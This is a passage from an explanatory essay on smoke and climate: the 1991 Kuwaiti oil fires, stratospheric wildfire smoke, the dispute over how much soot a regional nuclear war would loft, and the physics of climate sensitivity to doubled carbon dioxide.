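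It was dark and cold under the smoke. About 100 kilometres from the fires, the thickest parts of the plume let through 10% of the sunlight and absorbed 75 to 80%. In Bahrain, about 400 kilometres from Kuwait, May was about 4 °C colder than normal and the coldest for 35 years. Ordinary weather may have contributed to one cold month in one place, but the Meteorological Office also calculated that the plume lowered daytime temperatures by 4 to 6 °C in Kuwait City and by 1 to 3 °C in Bahrain when it was overhead, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1991) that April. Hobbs and Radke described the result as a small-scale imitation of nuclear winter, as did Sagan.

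Farther away, the monsoon did not fail, and the traces of smoke that other researchers reported from Hawaii and Wyoming were too small to affect the climate. Torres, Bhartia and Larko (2014), in *Space View of the 1991 Gulf War Kuwaiti Oil Fires*, found from satellite records that the smoke sometimes traveled farther than the flights alone would suggest, crossing the Sahara and reaching the North Atlantic.

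### Why the smoke stayed low

The smoke was hot enough to rise in ordinary air. Near noon, sunlight warmed it by about 25 °C per day, or roughly 8 °C per day when averaged over day and night. That is almost the same rate as in the earlier worked example, where smoke rose 2.6 kilometres a day through a typical troposphere. Hobbs and Radke saw some self-lofting, but it did not carry the smoke very high.

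They blame the stable air over the Gulf, where low-level temperature inversions, layers in which the air gets warmer with height, stop rising smoke much as the stratosphere does. Suppose an inversion is 500 metres deep and 5 °C warmer at the top than at the bottom. Smoke cools by about 5 °C as it rises through the layer, so it has to start about 10 °C warmer than the air around it, which takes more than a day of heating. Meanwhile, the wind spreads the smoke out and the heating weakens. The wells also burned as hundreds of separate fires, none intense enough to push smoke directly through the inversions.

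Researchers had this explanation before the American flights. Richard Small of Pacific-Sierra assumed less smoke than Turco did and predicted that most of it would rise only about 3 kilometres, which is what happened. Browning, Allam and Ballard (1991), in *Environmental effects from burning oil wells in Kuwait*, calculated that most of the smoke would stay in the lowest few kilometres, that days would be about 10 °C colder within 200 kilometres of the fires, and that the monsoon would change no more than it naturally does from year to year. Their model used satellite observations of the plume, so their results partly described fires that were already burning. In its note of 17 January, the Meteorological Office had expected small global effects without using such observations.

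A German team reached a similar result with a global model of the atmosphere and ocean in which winds carried the soot. *Climate response to smoke from the burning oil wells in Kuwait* (Bakan, 1991) reports cooling of 4 °C in the Gulf region, no statistically significant change elsewhere and no weakening of the Indian monsoon. Hobbs and Radke cite the paper's worst-case soot emissions as about 20 times what they measured. At least some of the German simulations therefore probably had far too much soot, which suggests that the error in the soot estimate alone does not explain the failed forecasts.

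Other parts of the explanation came only with the measurements:

| Reason for the small effect | Evidence from 1991 | Did anyone predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable air held the smoke down | No smoke above about 6 km | Yes, Small, and Browning and colleagues |
| The wells made little soot | 0.3 to 0.6% of the fuel became soot | In part, since Small assumed less smoke |
| Salt made the smoke paler | Salt was about 30% of the smoke's mass | No |
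| The particles took up water | Most could seed cloud droplets | No |

The salt came from brine that flowed out of the wells with the oil, and it turned some of the plumes white. Zimmer reports that the smoke was about half as dark as forecasters had expected, which reduced self-lofting. This is a weaker explanation than it seems for why the smoke did not rise far, because the smoke, though paler than pure oil smoke, was at least as absorbing as the smoke in the nuclear winter calculations. The combined plume absorbed 40 to 50% of the light it intercepted and scattered the rest, while the 1990 review by Turco and colleagues had assumed that smoke from burning cities would absorb only 35 to 40%.

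### What Kuwait changed

Turco told Zimmer that comparisons with nuclear winter had been "irrelevant", since the fires made less than 1% as much smoke as a full-scale nuclear war would. In the Los Alamos simulations, very small amounts of smoke soon rained out, so the outcome in Kuwait doesn't refute them.

But Turco had made his forecast by scaling down the methods he used for nuclear war, so its errors bear on those methods. He and his colleagues had assumed that burning petroleum turns 3 to 10% of its mass into soot, averaging 6%. Hobbs and Radke measured 0.3 to 0.6% in the combined plumes. Most of the petroleum burned in a war would be stored oil in pools, which makes more soot than a jet from a well. For two burning pools in Kuwait, they measured 1.6 and 2.8%. Petroleum supplied about a third of the 105 Tg of soot in the 1990 estimate. Replacing 6% with the average of the two pools lowers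 that total by about a fifth, to about 82 Tg, though this relies on measurements of only two fires.

The water uptake could matter more, because the 1990 estimate assumed that most of the soot would survive the first rain. Randy Cofer of NASA told Zimmer that a coating of 1% of a particle's mass can determine how it behaves in a cloud. Smoke from a burning city would contain different salts and sulphates than smoke from an oil well, and the Kuwaiti measurements do not show how easily rain would remove city smoke.

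The smoke may also have affected the monsoon in the opposite way from the forecasts. Thomas Sullivan of Livermore fed weather readings into a model built to track radioactive clouds, and his simulated smoke drifted over parts of India that had received heavy rain. The smoke might have made moisture fall there before it could reach the drier regions farther north. Sullivan said only that the coincidence deserved investigation.

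Zimmer concluded that "everyone was wrong". This is unfair to the British and German modellers, whose forecasts of local cooling and an intact monsoon came close. The scientists with the most frightening forecasts were wrong about the soot and about how high and how far the smoke would spread, but they were right that it would make the ground beneath it dark and cold.

### British Columbia, August 2017

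If stable air near the ground kept the Kuwaiti smoke low, similar or even paler smoke should keep rising once something lifts it above that air. On 12 August 2017, wildfires in British Columbia produced pyrocumulonimbus clouds, which are thunderstorms powered by a fire's heat. The storms carried smoke into the lower stratosphere, about 12 kilometres up.

Satellites followed the smoke for more than eight months. *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* (Yu, Toon and colleagues, 2019) reports that it reached 23 kilometres within two months, then sank by about half a kilometre a month, as air at those latitudes normally does. Without solar heating, the smoke should have sunk from the start. The main measurements came from an instrument on the International Space Station, which recorded how much sunlight the smoke blocked, and from a satellite that bounced laser pulses off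 it. A balloon over Wyoming that November found a layer of particles between 14 and 20 kilometres up, and another the following April found nearly nothing.

Yu and his co-workers then ran a climate model with different amounts and mixtures of smoke. The best match was 0.3 Tg of smoke, 2% of it black carbon and the rest organic matter. With 1% black carbon the smoke climbed to only 18 kilometres, and with 5% it reached 25. When they switched off the heating, the smoke drifted towards the pole and sank out of the stratosphere. Too little of it then reached the latitudes between 15 and 30 degrees north, where the satellites had seen it.

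They chose the 2% figure because it reproduced the climb, so matching its height doesn't by itself show that the model gets the rate of lofting right. A model that calculated the heating wrongly could have matched the climb with a different share of soot. Other evidence makes this less likely. Researchers had measured a similar share of black carbon in smoke from a Californian forest fire in 2013. The simulation with 2% also put roughly the right amount of smoke at lower latitudes. It reproduced the unusually low ozone and high water vapour that satellites found inside the plume, which show that the smoke had carried air up from the troposphere.

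In the university's press release, *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019), Toon says that scientists predicted this rise in the 1980s and that nobody had observed it before the 2017 fire. He had co-written the Los Alamos paper that made the prediction, and both he and Robock worked on the 2019 study. Supporters of the nuclear winter theory therefore did the modelling, but the satellite record of the rise does not depend on their model. That record could have contradicted the prediction, which was made three decades earlier.

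### How long the smoke lasted

Yu and colleagues also found that the smoke's lifetime in the stratosphere was about 150 days, while their model, which removed smoke only through winds and mixing, gave about 250. They attributed the difference to sunlight and ozone breaking down the smoke's organic matter, and represented all of this chemistry as a single reaction with ozone. They set the reaction's probability at one in a million collisions because that value fitted the observed decay. A value ten times higher would have cut the lifetime to 30 to 50 days.

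This evidence does not justify cutting the estimated length of a nuclear winter by 40%, because the reaction removes organic matter, which made up 98% of the forest smoke, and does not directly destroy black carbon. Most nuclear winter studies had left organic matter out because they assumed that chemistry would destroy it quickly, but in 2017 it lasted for months. Toon said that the cooling might be somewhat shorter than the models had predicted, but that work was continuing. One possible reason is that organic coatings make soot particles larger, so they fall sooner.

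Aircraft have since found such coatings. The Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Towering Wildfire Clouds Are Affecting the Stratosphere, and the Climate* describes a study that found extremely thick coatings on black carbon from wildfires. Organic gases and particles seem to condense on the soot as the plume rises rapidly and cools. Researchers became more confident in the result because an aircraft had sampled smoke within hours of a fire thunderstorm in Washington state in 2019.

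The Australian fires of 2019 and 2020 were a larger case. Yu, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent stratospheric warming due to 2019–2020 Australian wildfire smoke*, estimate that the fires put 0.9 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, of which 2.5% was black carbon. In their simulations, the smoke warmed the southern hemisphere's stratosphere by 1 °C for more than six months. They also calculate that the middle and high southern latitudes lost 10 to 20 Dobson units of ozone from August to December, compared with a typical total of about 300.

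### From forest smoke to burning cities

All of these fires were tiny by the standards of nuclear winter simulations. The last two columns of the table show how many times more soot there is in simulations that start with 5 or 150 Tg of pure black carbon:

| Source | Smoke (Tg) | Black carbon (Tg) | 5 Tg is larger by | 150 Tg is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, one day | 0.012 | 0.0034 | 1,500 times | 44,000 times |
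| British Columbia, 2017 | 0.3 | 0.006 | 830 times | 25,000 times |
| Australia, 2019–20 | 0.9 | 0.023 | 220 times | 6,700 times |

At the rate Hobbs and Radke measured, the burning Kuwaiti wells would have taken four years to make 5 Tg of soot and 120 years to make 150 Tg.

For a single city the gap is much smaller. Studies of nuclear war typically assume about 0.05 Tg of black carbon per weapon, roughly eight times as much as the British Columbian smoke contained. If that much soot reached the lower stratosphere, the 2017 observations give good reason to expect it to rise. How far it would rise is less certain. In simulations, smoke from cities climbs to 50 kilometres or more because it is much richer in soot than wildfire smoke, but the 2017 smoke stopped at less than half that height. The 2017 plume was also too small to test the self-shading of very large clouds.

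The wildfires can't be used to measure the soot from burning buildings, plastics and fuel stores, or to determine how high such smoke would start. The smoke over British Columbia began its climb at 12 kilometres because thunderstorms had already lifted it there. The smoke over Kuwait began near the ground and stayed in the lower troposphere, even though it contained plenty of soot and the sunlight above it was strong. Simulations that start with soot in the upper troposphere assume it has already been lifted there, which did not happen in Kuwait.

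The National Academies recommend that researchers test a range of starting heights, amounts and compositions instead of relying on simple assumptions about starting height. They call the removal of soot by rain and cloud "a major unknown". For 2017, Yu and colleagues inferred the mass of smoke that reached the stratosphere, which doesn't show how much the storms rained out on the way up.

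## The dispute over how much soot a nuclear war would produce

Two groups have used the same climate model to simulate a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small bombs. Mills and colleagues found cooling that lasted for decades, while a team at Los Alamos found slight cooling that was statistically detectable for at most five years. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, attributes the difference to how much black carbon each group put into the model and the altitude at which it started.

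When the Los Alamos team started the climate model with 5 Tg of black carbon at 9 to 13 kilometres, much as Mills's group had done, temperature and rainfall changed about as much as in the earlier studies. Both sides therefore agree on roughly what 5 Tg at that height would do to the climate, but disagree about whether burning cities would lift that much soot that high.

### Where the 5 Tg comes from

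The 5 Tg in Mills's simulation goes back to the 2007 estimate by Toon and colleagues, in which 2% of the fuel turns into soot and rain immediately removes a fifth of that. Working backwards from 5 Tg gives the average amount of fuel that has to burn in 100 fires of 13 square kilometres each:

fuel = 5 × 10⁹ kg ÷ (1.3 × 10⁹ m² × 0.02 × 0.8) ≈ 240 kg per m²

That fuel load is almost a quarter of a tonne per square metre of ground, including streets and yards. Robock and colleagues wrote that the climate changes in their simulation were so large partly because fuel loads in modern cities are "quite high".

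The figure for how much soot rain removes comes from laboratory work and wildfires. Mills's group put the soot between 9 and 13.5 kilometres to match simulations of the smoke from Hamburg in 1943 and from a 2001 forest fire in Alberta. Hess points out that the stratosphere begins at about 11 kilometres over Hamburg but at 16 to 19 over India and Pakistan. Soot at those heights over South Asia is still in the troposphere, where rain can remove it before sunlight lifts it the several kilometres to the stratosphere. In Mills's simulation, 60 to 70% of the soot reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks.

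### The Los Alamos simulation

In *A Preliminary Examination of the Injection of Soot into the Stratosphere*, Reisner (2015) identified the fraction of soot that reaches the stratosphere as a primary influence on the climate. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos tried to calculate that fraction by simulating the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke. They then used the result as input to a climate model.

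They simulated a fire in a generic suburb, ten kilometres by ten, based on Atlanta, Georgia. They chose Atlanta because they had data on its buildings and vegetation and, Hess reports, because as employees of a nuclear weapons laboratory they were reluctant to target a foreign city. They lit the fire at 400,000 points in dry, stable air. They concentrated on simulations without rubble, which can starve a fire of oxygen, because they wanted a worst case.

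The 100 fires made 3.7 Tg of black carbon, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 kilometres. Most stayed below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78% within two months. The soot in the model had an e-folding time of 4.2 years, half as long as when the team used Mills's starting heights. The remaining cooling mostly affected the far north, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

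The total of 3.7 Tg is close to the older estimate of 5 Tg only because two large differences nearly cancel. According to Robock's group, the suburb held 9.1 kilograms of fuel per square metre, or about 0.9 Tg in all. That is a fifth of the fuel that Toon's method assigns to the 13 square kilometres that burn in a crowded Indian city. But the Los Alamos team assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, while Toon's group had assumed that soot was 2% of the fuel's weight. Reisner's team later estimated that this had overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. Correcting for that reduces their total to between 0.04 and 0.4 Tg, less than a tenth of the older estimate.

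The same figures imply that most of the suburb did not burn. Each fire made 0.037 Tg of soot. If the fuel was half carbon, as wood is, this soot came from about 0.07 Tg, or 8%, of the suburb's fuel.

### The exchange of 2019

In a published comment, Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected mainly that the simulated fire was not a firestorm. The Los Alamos team answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (Reisner, Koo and colleagues, 2019). The standard American handbook on nuclear weapons lists four conditions for a firestorm, based on the mass fires of the Second World War: a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres, half the buildings alight at the same time, wind below 3.6 metres per second, and at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. The suburb had less than a quarter of that fuel density, and the 13 square kilometres around the target had 1.4 kilograms per square metre.

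When Reisner's team reran the fire with 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre instead of about 10, the soot doubled. With 720 kilograms, it increased only sixfold. They explain that a fierce fire uses up oxygen faster than the wind can replace it. If their correction of 10 to 100 times also applies here, 100 fires with 720 kilograms per square metre would produce between 0.2 and 2 Tg of soot, whereas Toon's method would give about 15 Tg. The two groups would therefore disagree about the soot even if they agreed about the fuel, because Toon's group assumed that all of it burns.

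Robock's group also objected that the simulation covered only 40 minutes, while the fires in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo lasted for hours. Reisner's team replied that paper and other thin fuels burn first and produce most of the soot that can rise high, while furniture and other thick fuels burn or smoulder later and less of their smoke reaches the upper air. This is plausible for a suburb, but it is hard to reconcile with their point about oxygen. If a shortage of oxygen delays the burning of a dense city centre, much of the fuel is still there after 40 minutes, and the simulation ends too early to show how high its smoke would rise.

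The Los Alamos team had a better answer on wind. Robock's group thought it was too strong for a firestorm, but the team gave the surface speed as 2.4 metres per second, which is below the limit for one. The team had left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses, which can push smoke higher, and agreed that this needed research. It added that the clouds formed by this condensation might also rain out more than the 20% of soot that Mills's group had assumed.

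The Los Alamos team also agreed that their simulation had not produced a firestorm. They argued that one was unlikely in India or Pakistan because concrete buildings burn poorly and the blast would turn them into rubble that smothers fires. Hess reports that by 2019, Reisner's simulations of a 100-kiloton explosion over Los Angeles or Chicago had not produced a firestorm either.

Robock's group showed that the 2018 result does not apply to a crowded city centre. The reply gave a good reason to doubt that soot increases in proportion to fuel, as Toon's formula assumes. Neither side had measured how much flammable material there is in Karachi or Mumbai.

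### What there is to burn

A third group, at Livermore, showed how much the climate effect depends on that measurement. Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues simulated the smoke plumes with a weather model and passed the soot to a global climate model. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) reports that if 10 kilograms of fuel burned per square metre, the soot was soon removed from the troposphere and had no effect on the global climate. With 160 kilograms per square metre and 100 simultaneous fires like the historical firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

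Wagman's group thus got results like those of Los Alamos with a suburb's fuel, and results closer to Mills's, though shorter, with a dense city's. They assumed the second set of fires would behave like firestorms, so their work doesn't answer the argument about concrete and rubble. The estimates of fuel differ enormously:

| Case | Fuel per square metre of ground (kg) |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos suburb, 13 km² around the target | 1.4 |
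| Los Alamos suburb, whole area | 9.1 |
| Livermore, low case (fuel burned) | 10 |
| American cities, by inventory | 14 to 21 |
| Minimum for a firestorm | 40 |
| Livermore, high case (fuel burned) | 160 |
| Average needed for 5 Tg | 240 |
| Hamburg, 1943 | 120 to 470 |
| Top 50 targets in India and Pakistan, by Toon's method | 126 to 945 |

The inventory of American cities, from a 1991 study that the National Academies cite, gives 7.7 kilograms of fuel per square metre for residential areas in the South, so the Los Alamos figure is reasonable for a suburb of Atlanta. Toon's method uses 11 tonnes of fuel per person everywhere, but a later study of Washington, DC, found from 3.2 to 37.9 tonnes per person, depending on land use.

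The Academies also list two surveys from Kanpur, in northern India. In the early 1990s, researchers recorded the combustible material in 35 residential buildings and 8 office buildings. They found an average of 30 kilograms per square metre of floor in the homes and 19 in the offices. To compare this with the table, suppose that four-storey homes cover half the ground in a crowded district:

fuel = 30 kg per m² of floor × 4 floors × 0.5 = 60 kg per m² of ground

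This is enough for a firestorm by the handbook's standard, but only about a sixth of the 350 kilograms that Toon's method gives for the most crowded parts of Indian cities. Reaching 350 would require 23-storey buildings. If every fire had 60 kilograms to burn, Toon's formula would give about 1.2 Tg of soot instead of 5.

The surveys are small and more than thirty years old, and they leave out vehicles, fuel depots and anything else outside the buildings. A district of warehouses could hold far more. Still, they are measurements from an Indian city, and they suggest a figure well above the one for the Los Alamos suburb and well below Toon's estimate. The 60-kilogram figure falls between the two Livermore cases, so those results don't show whether the smoke would reach the stratosphere.

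The office survey is also relevant to the argument about concrete. Movable contents made up 88% of the fuel, and nearly all of the fuel was wood and paper. A concrete frame does not remove any of this fuel, although a collapsing frame might bury it.

### Water in the plume

The question about clouds that the Los Alamos team had left open turned out to be important. Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, used theory and detailed simulations of rising smoke to calculate that a completely dry plume would have to be at least 60 °C warmer than its surroundings at the top of the boundary layer, the lowest kilometre or so of air, to keep rising to the tropopause. In their simulations, dry firestorm plumes had at most half that temperature excess, while moist plumes reached the stratosphere.

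Each gram of water vapour that condenses in a kilogram of air warms the air by about 2.5 °C. Humid monsoon air can hold 15 grams or more at the surface, enough for about 37 °C of warming if all of it condenses, compared with about 12 °C for dry winter air holding 5 grams. Plumes lose some of this advantage as they rise and mix with drier air, but the difference suggests that the same fire could send smoke much higher in July than in January.

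Mills's group found that a war in May had nearly the same effect as one in January. But their simulations started with the soot already in the upper troposphere, so the season could not affect how it got there.

Tarshish and Romps say that their result casts doubt on earlier work that neglected moisture. That includes the 2018 Los Alamos simulation, in which the dry air could have kept the smoke low whatever the fuel. The 5 Tg estimate could still be wrong, because the water that lifts the smoke also forms cloud droplets and rain, which may wash much of the soot out on the way up. The smoke from Kuwait took up water more readily than forecasters had expected. Researchers have to calculate the lifting and the washout in the same simulation to know how much soot reaches the stratosphere.

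### Hiroshima, Hamburg and Nagasaki

The best reason to take the higher estimates seriously is that bombing caused firestorms in Hamburg, Dresden and Hiroshima. According to Hess, Hamburg had between 120 and 470 kilograms of wood per square metre, depending on how densely its blocks were built. The 5 Tg estimate is based on an average of 240, which is within that range, so it in effect treats the centres of South Asian cities as if they would burn like Hamburg.

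Hamburg burned after an attack with conventional incendiary bombs, which produced little of the rubble that a nuclear blast would leave. Hiroshima is the only city where a nuclear weapon caused a firestorm, and its buildings were mostly wooden. The nuclear weapon that hit Nagasaki three days later did not cause a firestorm, probably because of the city's uneven terrain. Two cases are too few to estimate how likely a nuclear weapon is to cause a firestorm. But if only half of the 100 bombs caused fires like Hiroshima's and the rest produced no soot, the total would fall from 5 to 2.5 Tg.

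Nobody measured how much soot these fires made or how much of it reached the stratosphere. The smoke heights for Hamburg that Mills's group relied on come from a later simulation. The National Academies also warn that historical city fires may be poor guides, because building materials, city layouts and fire safety standards have changed. Some of those changes, such as the greater use of plastics, could add soot.

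### What the National Academies concluded

At the request of the US Congress, the Academies reviewed the whole subject and published their report in June 2025. The committee did no quantitative modelling of its own and did not link specific wars to specific outcomes, so the report neither confirms nor rejects the 5 Tg figure. The committee described the physics of radiation and climate as "relatively well understood" and found greater uncertainty about fires and their emissions, and about how ecosystems and societies would respond.

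The committee proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It also asked for a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets. The choice of targets could matter as much as the fire physics, because Toon's group had assumed that both countries would aim at the most crowded districts, and a bomb dropped on an airfield would burn far less material.

Its main recommendation is a series of model intercomparisons, in which several groups model the same problem and compare results. Researchers at each stage would give those at the next a lower and an upper bound instead of a single figure. Climate modellers already do much of this, and another set of climate simulations starting with 5 Tg would add little, so fire models are a better place to begin. If Los Alamos, Livermore and the university groups all simulated the same district with the same fuel and weather,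 they could see whether oxygen, moisture or rubble explains their different results. The committee did not say which of its many recommendations should come first, although it suggested that the larger uncertainties might guide the choice.

No result from 2026 has settled how much soot a nuclear war would produce. Two papers from that year concern what happens once the soot is in the atmosphere. One simulates a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia, starting with 5 Tg of soot in the stratosphere. The other, listed in Robock's *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict*, gives other researchers access to the output of climate and impact models.

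A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027 on the physical and social effects of nuclear war, locally, regionally and worldwide. Its report will be the first UN study of the environmental effects since 1988. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate* (Ross, 2025) reports that China was the only nuclear-armed state that voted for the panel and that the United States abstained.

### Weapons laboratories and disarmament funders

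Ross, a doctoral candidate in history at Georgetown University, argues that scientists' findings tend to follow their employers' interests. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at Los Alamos and Livermore, which belong to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, have generally doubted it. Ross thinks institutions that design nuclear weapons have a reason to prefer findings of mild effects, because threatening a first strike makes less sense if even a successful one would bring famine to the attacker. He also complains that these institutions' scientists call the university groups "the nuclear winter community" and do not collaborate with them.

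Ross's main example of the laboratories' attitude is a remark by Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, who co-wrote the 2019 reply. Dubey told the Academies' committee in 2023 that the subject had implications for national security and that scientists needed to be "very objective" and "very even handed". Ross takes this as a preference for moderate estimates regardless of the observations. One spoken aside is weak evidence for that, and Dubey could equally have been urging caution.

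The record fits Ross's pattern only in part. In 1985 a Los Alamos team produced the simulations in which sunlight lifted the smoke and prolonged the cold, an effect on which today's severe forecasts depend. The 2020 Livermore study, which found cooling when enough fuel burned, received money from the same security administration that sponsored the 2018 Los Alamos paper. Los Alamos also assumed that all burned carbon becomes soot, which raised its estimate and would be an odd choice for anyone who wanted a low one.

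Affiliation did affect one important input, though. The simulation used an American suburb instead of an Indian or Pakistani one, partly because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to simulate an attack on a named foreign city. That choice reduced the amount of fuel, and it could have happened without anyone wanting a mild result.

Ross grants that the other side was not politically neutral either. Robock names Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among his funders, and announces a $4 million nuclear winter research programme that the institute supports. In 2022 he, Toon, Turco and Stenchikov received the Future of Life Award. His page also promotes the treaty to ban nuclear weapons. These commitments are a reason to check the choice of 5 Tg from a range of 1 to 5, just as the laboratories' interests are a reason to check the choice of Atlanta. Checking either choice means finding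 out how much fuel there is and what happens when it burns.

### How to measure the source term

The cheapest useful measurement is a survey of fuel. Researchers could record everything combustible in the streets and buildings of randomly chosen blocks in the largest Indian and Pakistani cities. Hess recommends on-site surveys that include cladding and insulation, which satellite images can't identify reliably. On the evidence from both laboratories, an average fuel load near 10 kilograms per square metre would make a global effect from 100 small bombs very unlikely, while an average above 160 would remove the strongest reason for dismissing that effect.

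As a next step, fire engineers could burn full-sized furnished rooms and collapsed concrete buildings with furniture inside, weighing the fuel before and after and collecting the soot. This would test how much fuel burns and how much of it becomes soot, two quantities on which the groups differ by a factor of ten or more. It could also show whether rubble puts a fire out or only slows it down.

Test fires are too small to show how much soot rain removes as smoke rises through a storm cloud. To measure this, aircraft would have to sample the smoke above and below the cloud when a wildfire spreads into a town and produces its own thunderstorm. Rain removes soot but hardly any carbon monoxide, so if the ratio of soot to carbon monoxide were half as high above the cloud as below it, about half of the soot would have washed out, rather than the fifth that Toon's group assumed.

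## How much warming follows from doubled carbon dioxide

Climate scientists know how much carbon dioxide is in the air, so their hardest question is how strongly the Earth responds to it. They usually express this as the equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The standard estimate was 1.5 to 4.5 °C for most of the past forty years and is now 2.5 to 4 °C.

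### The height from which heat escapes

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and has to send the same amount back to space as infrared. An object radiates that much at about −18 °C, yet the ground averages about 15 °C. The ground can be warmer because most of the infrared that reaches space comes from the air, on average from about 5 kilometres up, where the temperature is about −18 °C.

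At wavelengths that carbon dioxide absorbs strongly, little radiation from the ground reaches space directly. The infrared that escapes is emitted mainly by air near the height where the carbon dioxide overhead has an optical depth of about 1. Adding carbon dioxide raises that height. Higher air in the troposphere is colder and emits less, so the Earth loses less heat than it gains. It warms until air at the new height emits as much as air at the old height did.

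Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared only weakly at the edges of its main absorption band, so radiation from the ground and from water vapour low in the air still escapes there. *Stratospheric cooling and amplification of radiative forcing with rising carbon dioxide* (Cohen, Pincus and Polvani, 2026) describes how extra gas blocks this radiation and replaces it with weaker emission from the cold stratosphere. In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström argued that carbon dioxide already absorbed all the infrared it could, so adding more would change nothing. He was nearly right about the middle of the band, where the radiation that escapes already comes from the stratosphere.

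Carbon dioxide's absorption weakens roughly exponentially towards the edges of its absorption band, so each doubling of the gas blocks about the same extra width of the spectrum. This is why scientists quote the warming per doubling. Going from 280 to 560 parts per million has about the same effect as going from 560 to 1,120.

### From 1.2 degrees to 3

Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) estimate the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide at 3.93 ± 0.47 watts per square metre. Their chapter, *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, is part of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

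To find the warming without feedbacks, one needs to know how much more heat the Earth sheds when it is one degree warmer. One degree is 0.35% of the surface's 288 kelvins, so by the fourth-power rule used earlier for smoke, the 240 watts increase by about 1.4%, or 3.3 watts. Detailed calculations give 3.2, so

warming without feedbacks = 3.93 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 1.2 °C

Amplifying feedbacks reduce the amount of extra heat that escapes for each degree. If they hold back 1.9 of the 3.2 watts, only 1.3 get away, and the surface has to warm further before the Earth is back in balance:

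final warming = 3.93 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.0 °C

This calculation is the earlier feedback formula with f at about 0.6. If an extra 1.6 watts per square metre escape to space for each degree of warming, doubled carbon dioxide warms the planet by 2.5 °C. If only 1.0 watt escapes, the warming is 3.9 °C. Both values are 0.3 watts from the middle value of 1.3, but the first lowers the warming by about half a degree, while the second raises it by nearly a whole degree. Uncertainty in the feedbacks therefore extends the range of warming further above the middle estimate than below it.

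Water vapour is the largest feedback. Air can hold about 7% more of it for each degree of warming, and relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of that maximum, hardly changes. In the tropics, the upper air also warms more than the surface and radiates the extra heat away, which cancels part of the warming from water vapour. Scientists therefore usually count the two effects together.

Air and clouds weaken the feedback from snow and ice by hiding about two-thirds of any change in the brightness of the surface. Satellite studies agree that the loss of Arctic sea ice amplifies warming, but their estimates of the feedback range from 0.16 to 0.31 watts per square metre per degree of warming.

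The table gives the IPCC chapter's estimates, in watts per square metre per degree. The last column shows the final warming if one feedback varies across its range and the others keep their central values:

| Feedback | Central estimate | 90% range | Final warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water vapour and upper-air warming | 1.30 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 2.9 to 4.1 |
| Snow and ice | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 2.8 to 4.3 |
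| Clouds | 0.42 | −0.10 to 0.94 | 2.3 to 6.1 |

With every feedback at its central value, the Earth loses an extra 1.16 watts per square metre to space for each degree of warming, and doubled carbon dioxide warms it by 3.4 °C. The chapter's best estimate is 3 °C because it also uses other kinds of evidence.

### Why clouds are so hard

Clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping infrared, and the balance depends on their height. The low sheets of cloud over cool subtropical seas reflect a lot of sunlight but trap little infrared, because their tops are nearly as warm as the water. If warming breaks up these sheets, the dark sea beneath absorbs more sunlight.

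About 70% of the disagreement among models about climate sensitivity comes from clouds, mostly low ones. Low clouds are too small and shallow for a global model to simulate directly, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas, and different formulas give different answers.

As the world warms, the tops of high clouds rise but stay at about the same temperature, so they send no more heat to space even though the ground below is hotter. Forster and colleagues estimate that this adds 0.22 watts per degree. The broad, flat tops of tropical storm clouds probably shrink, which lets more heat escape and takes away about 0.15, but their confidence in that figure is low. Farther from the equator, some cloud ice turns into liquid droplets that reflect more sunlight, which slightly damps the warming. Taking all cloud types together, Forster and colleagues find it very unlikely that clouds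 damp the warming overall.

### Forty years at 1.5 to 4.5

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius made the first calculation in 1896 and got 5 to 6 °C. He worked by hand, from poor data on how strongly the gases absorb infrared. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald used a computer model of a single column of air, the same type of model that TTAPS later used for smoke. In their model, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the surface by about 1.3 °C with the amount of water vapour held fixed, and by a little over 2 °C with relative humidity held fixed. The first figure is close to the 1.2 °C derived above, and the second is higher because of the added water vapour.

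In 1979 a US National Research Council committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubled carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 to 4.5 °C of warming. The committee drew on early three-dimensional models from Manabe's group and from James Hansen's group at NASA. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues note in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020) that the committee attached no probability to this range. The IPCC raised the lower limit to 2 °C in 2007 but returned to 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 2013, this time giving at least a 66% chance that the true value lay within the range.

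One reason for the standstill is that decades of work on climate models did not bring their cloud feedbacks into agreement. Another is that the warming so far is a poor guide without good knowledge of aerosols, fine particles from burning fuel and other sources that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Taking rounded inputs from the IPCC chapter, people have added a forcing of 2.72 watts per square metre since 1750, the Earth has warmed by about 1.3 °C, and it is still gaining about 0.8 watts. The heat it sheds for each degree is then

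(2.72 − 0.8) ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.5 watts per square metre

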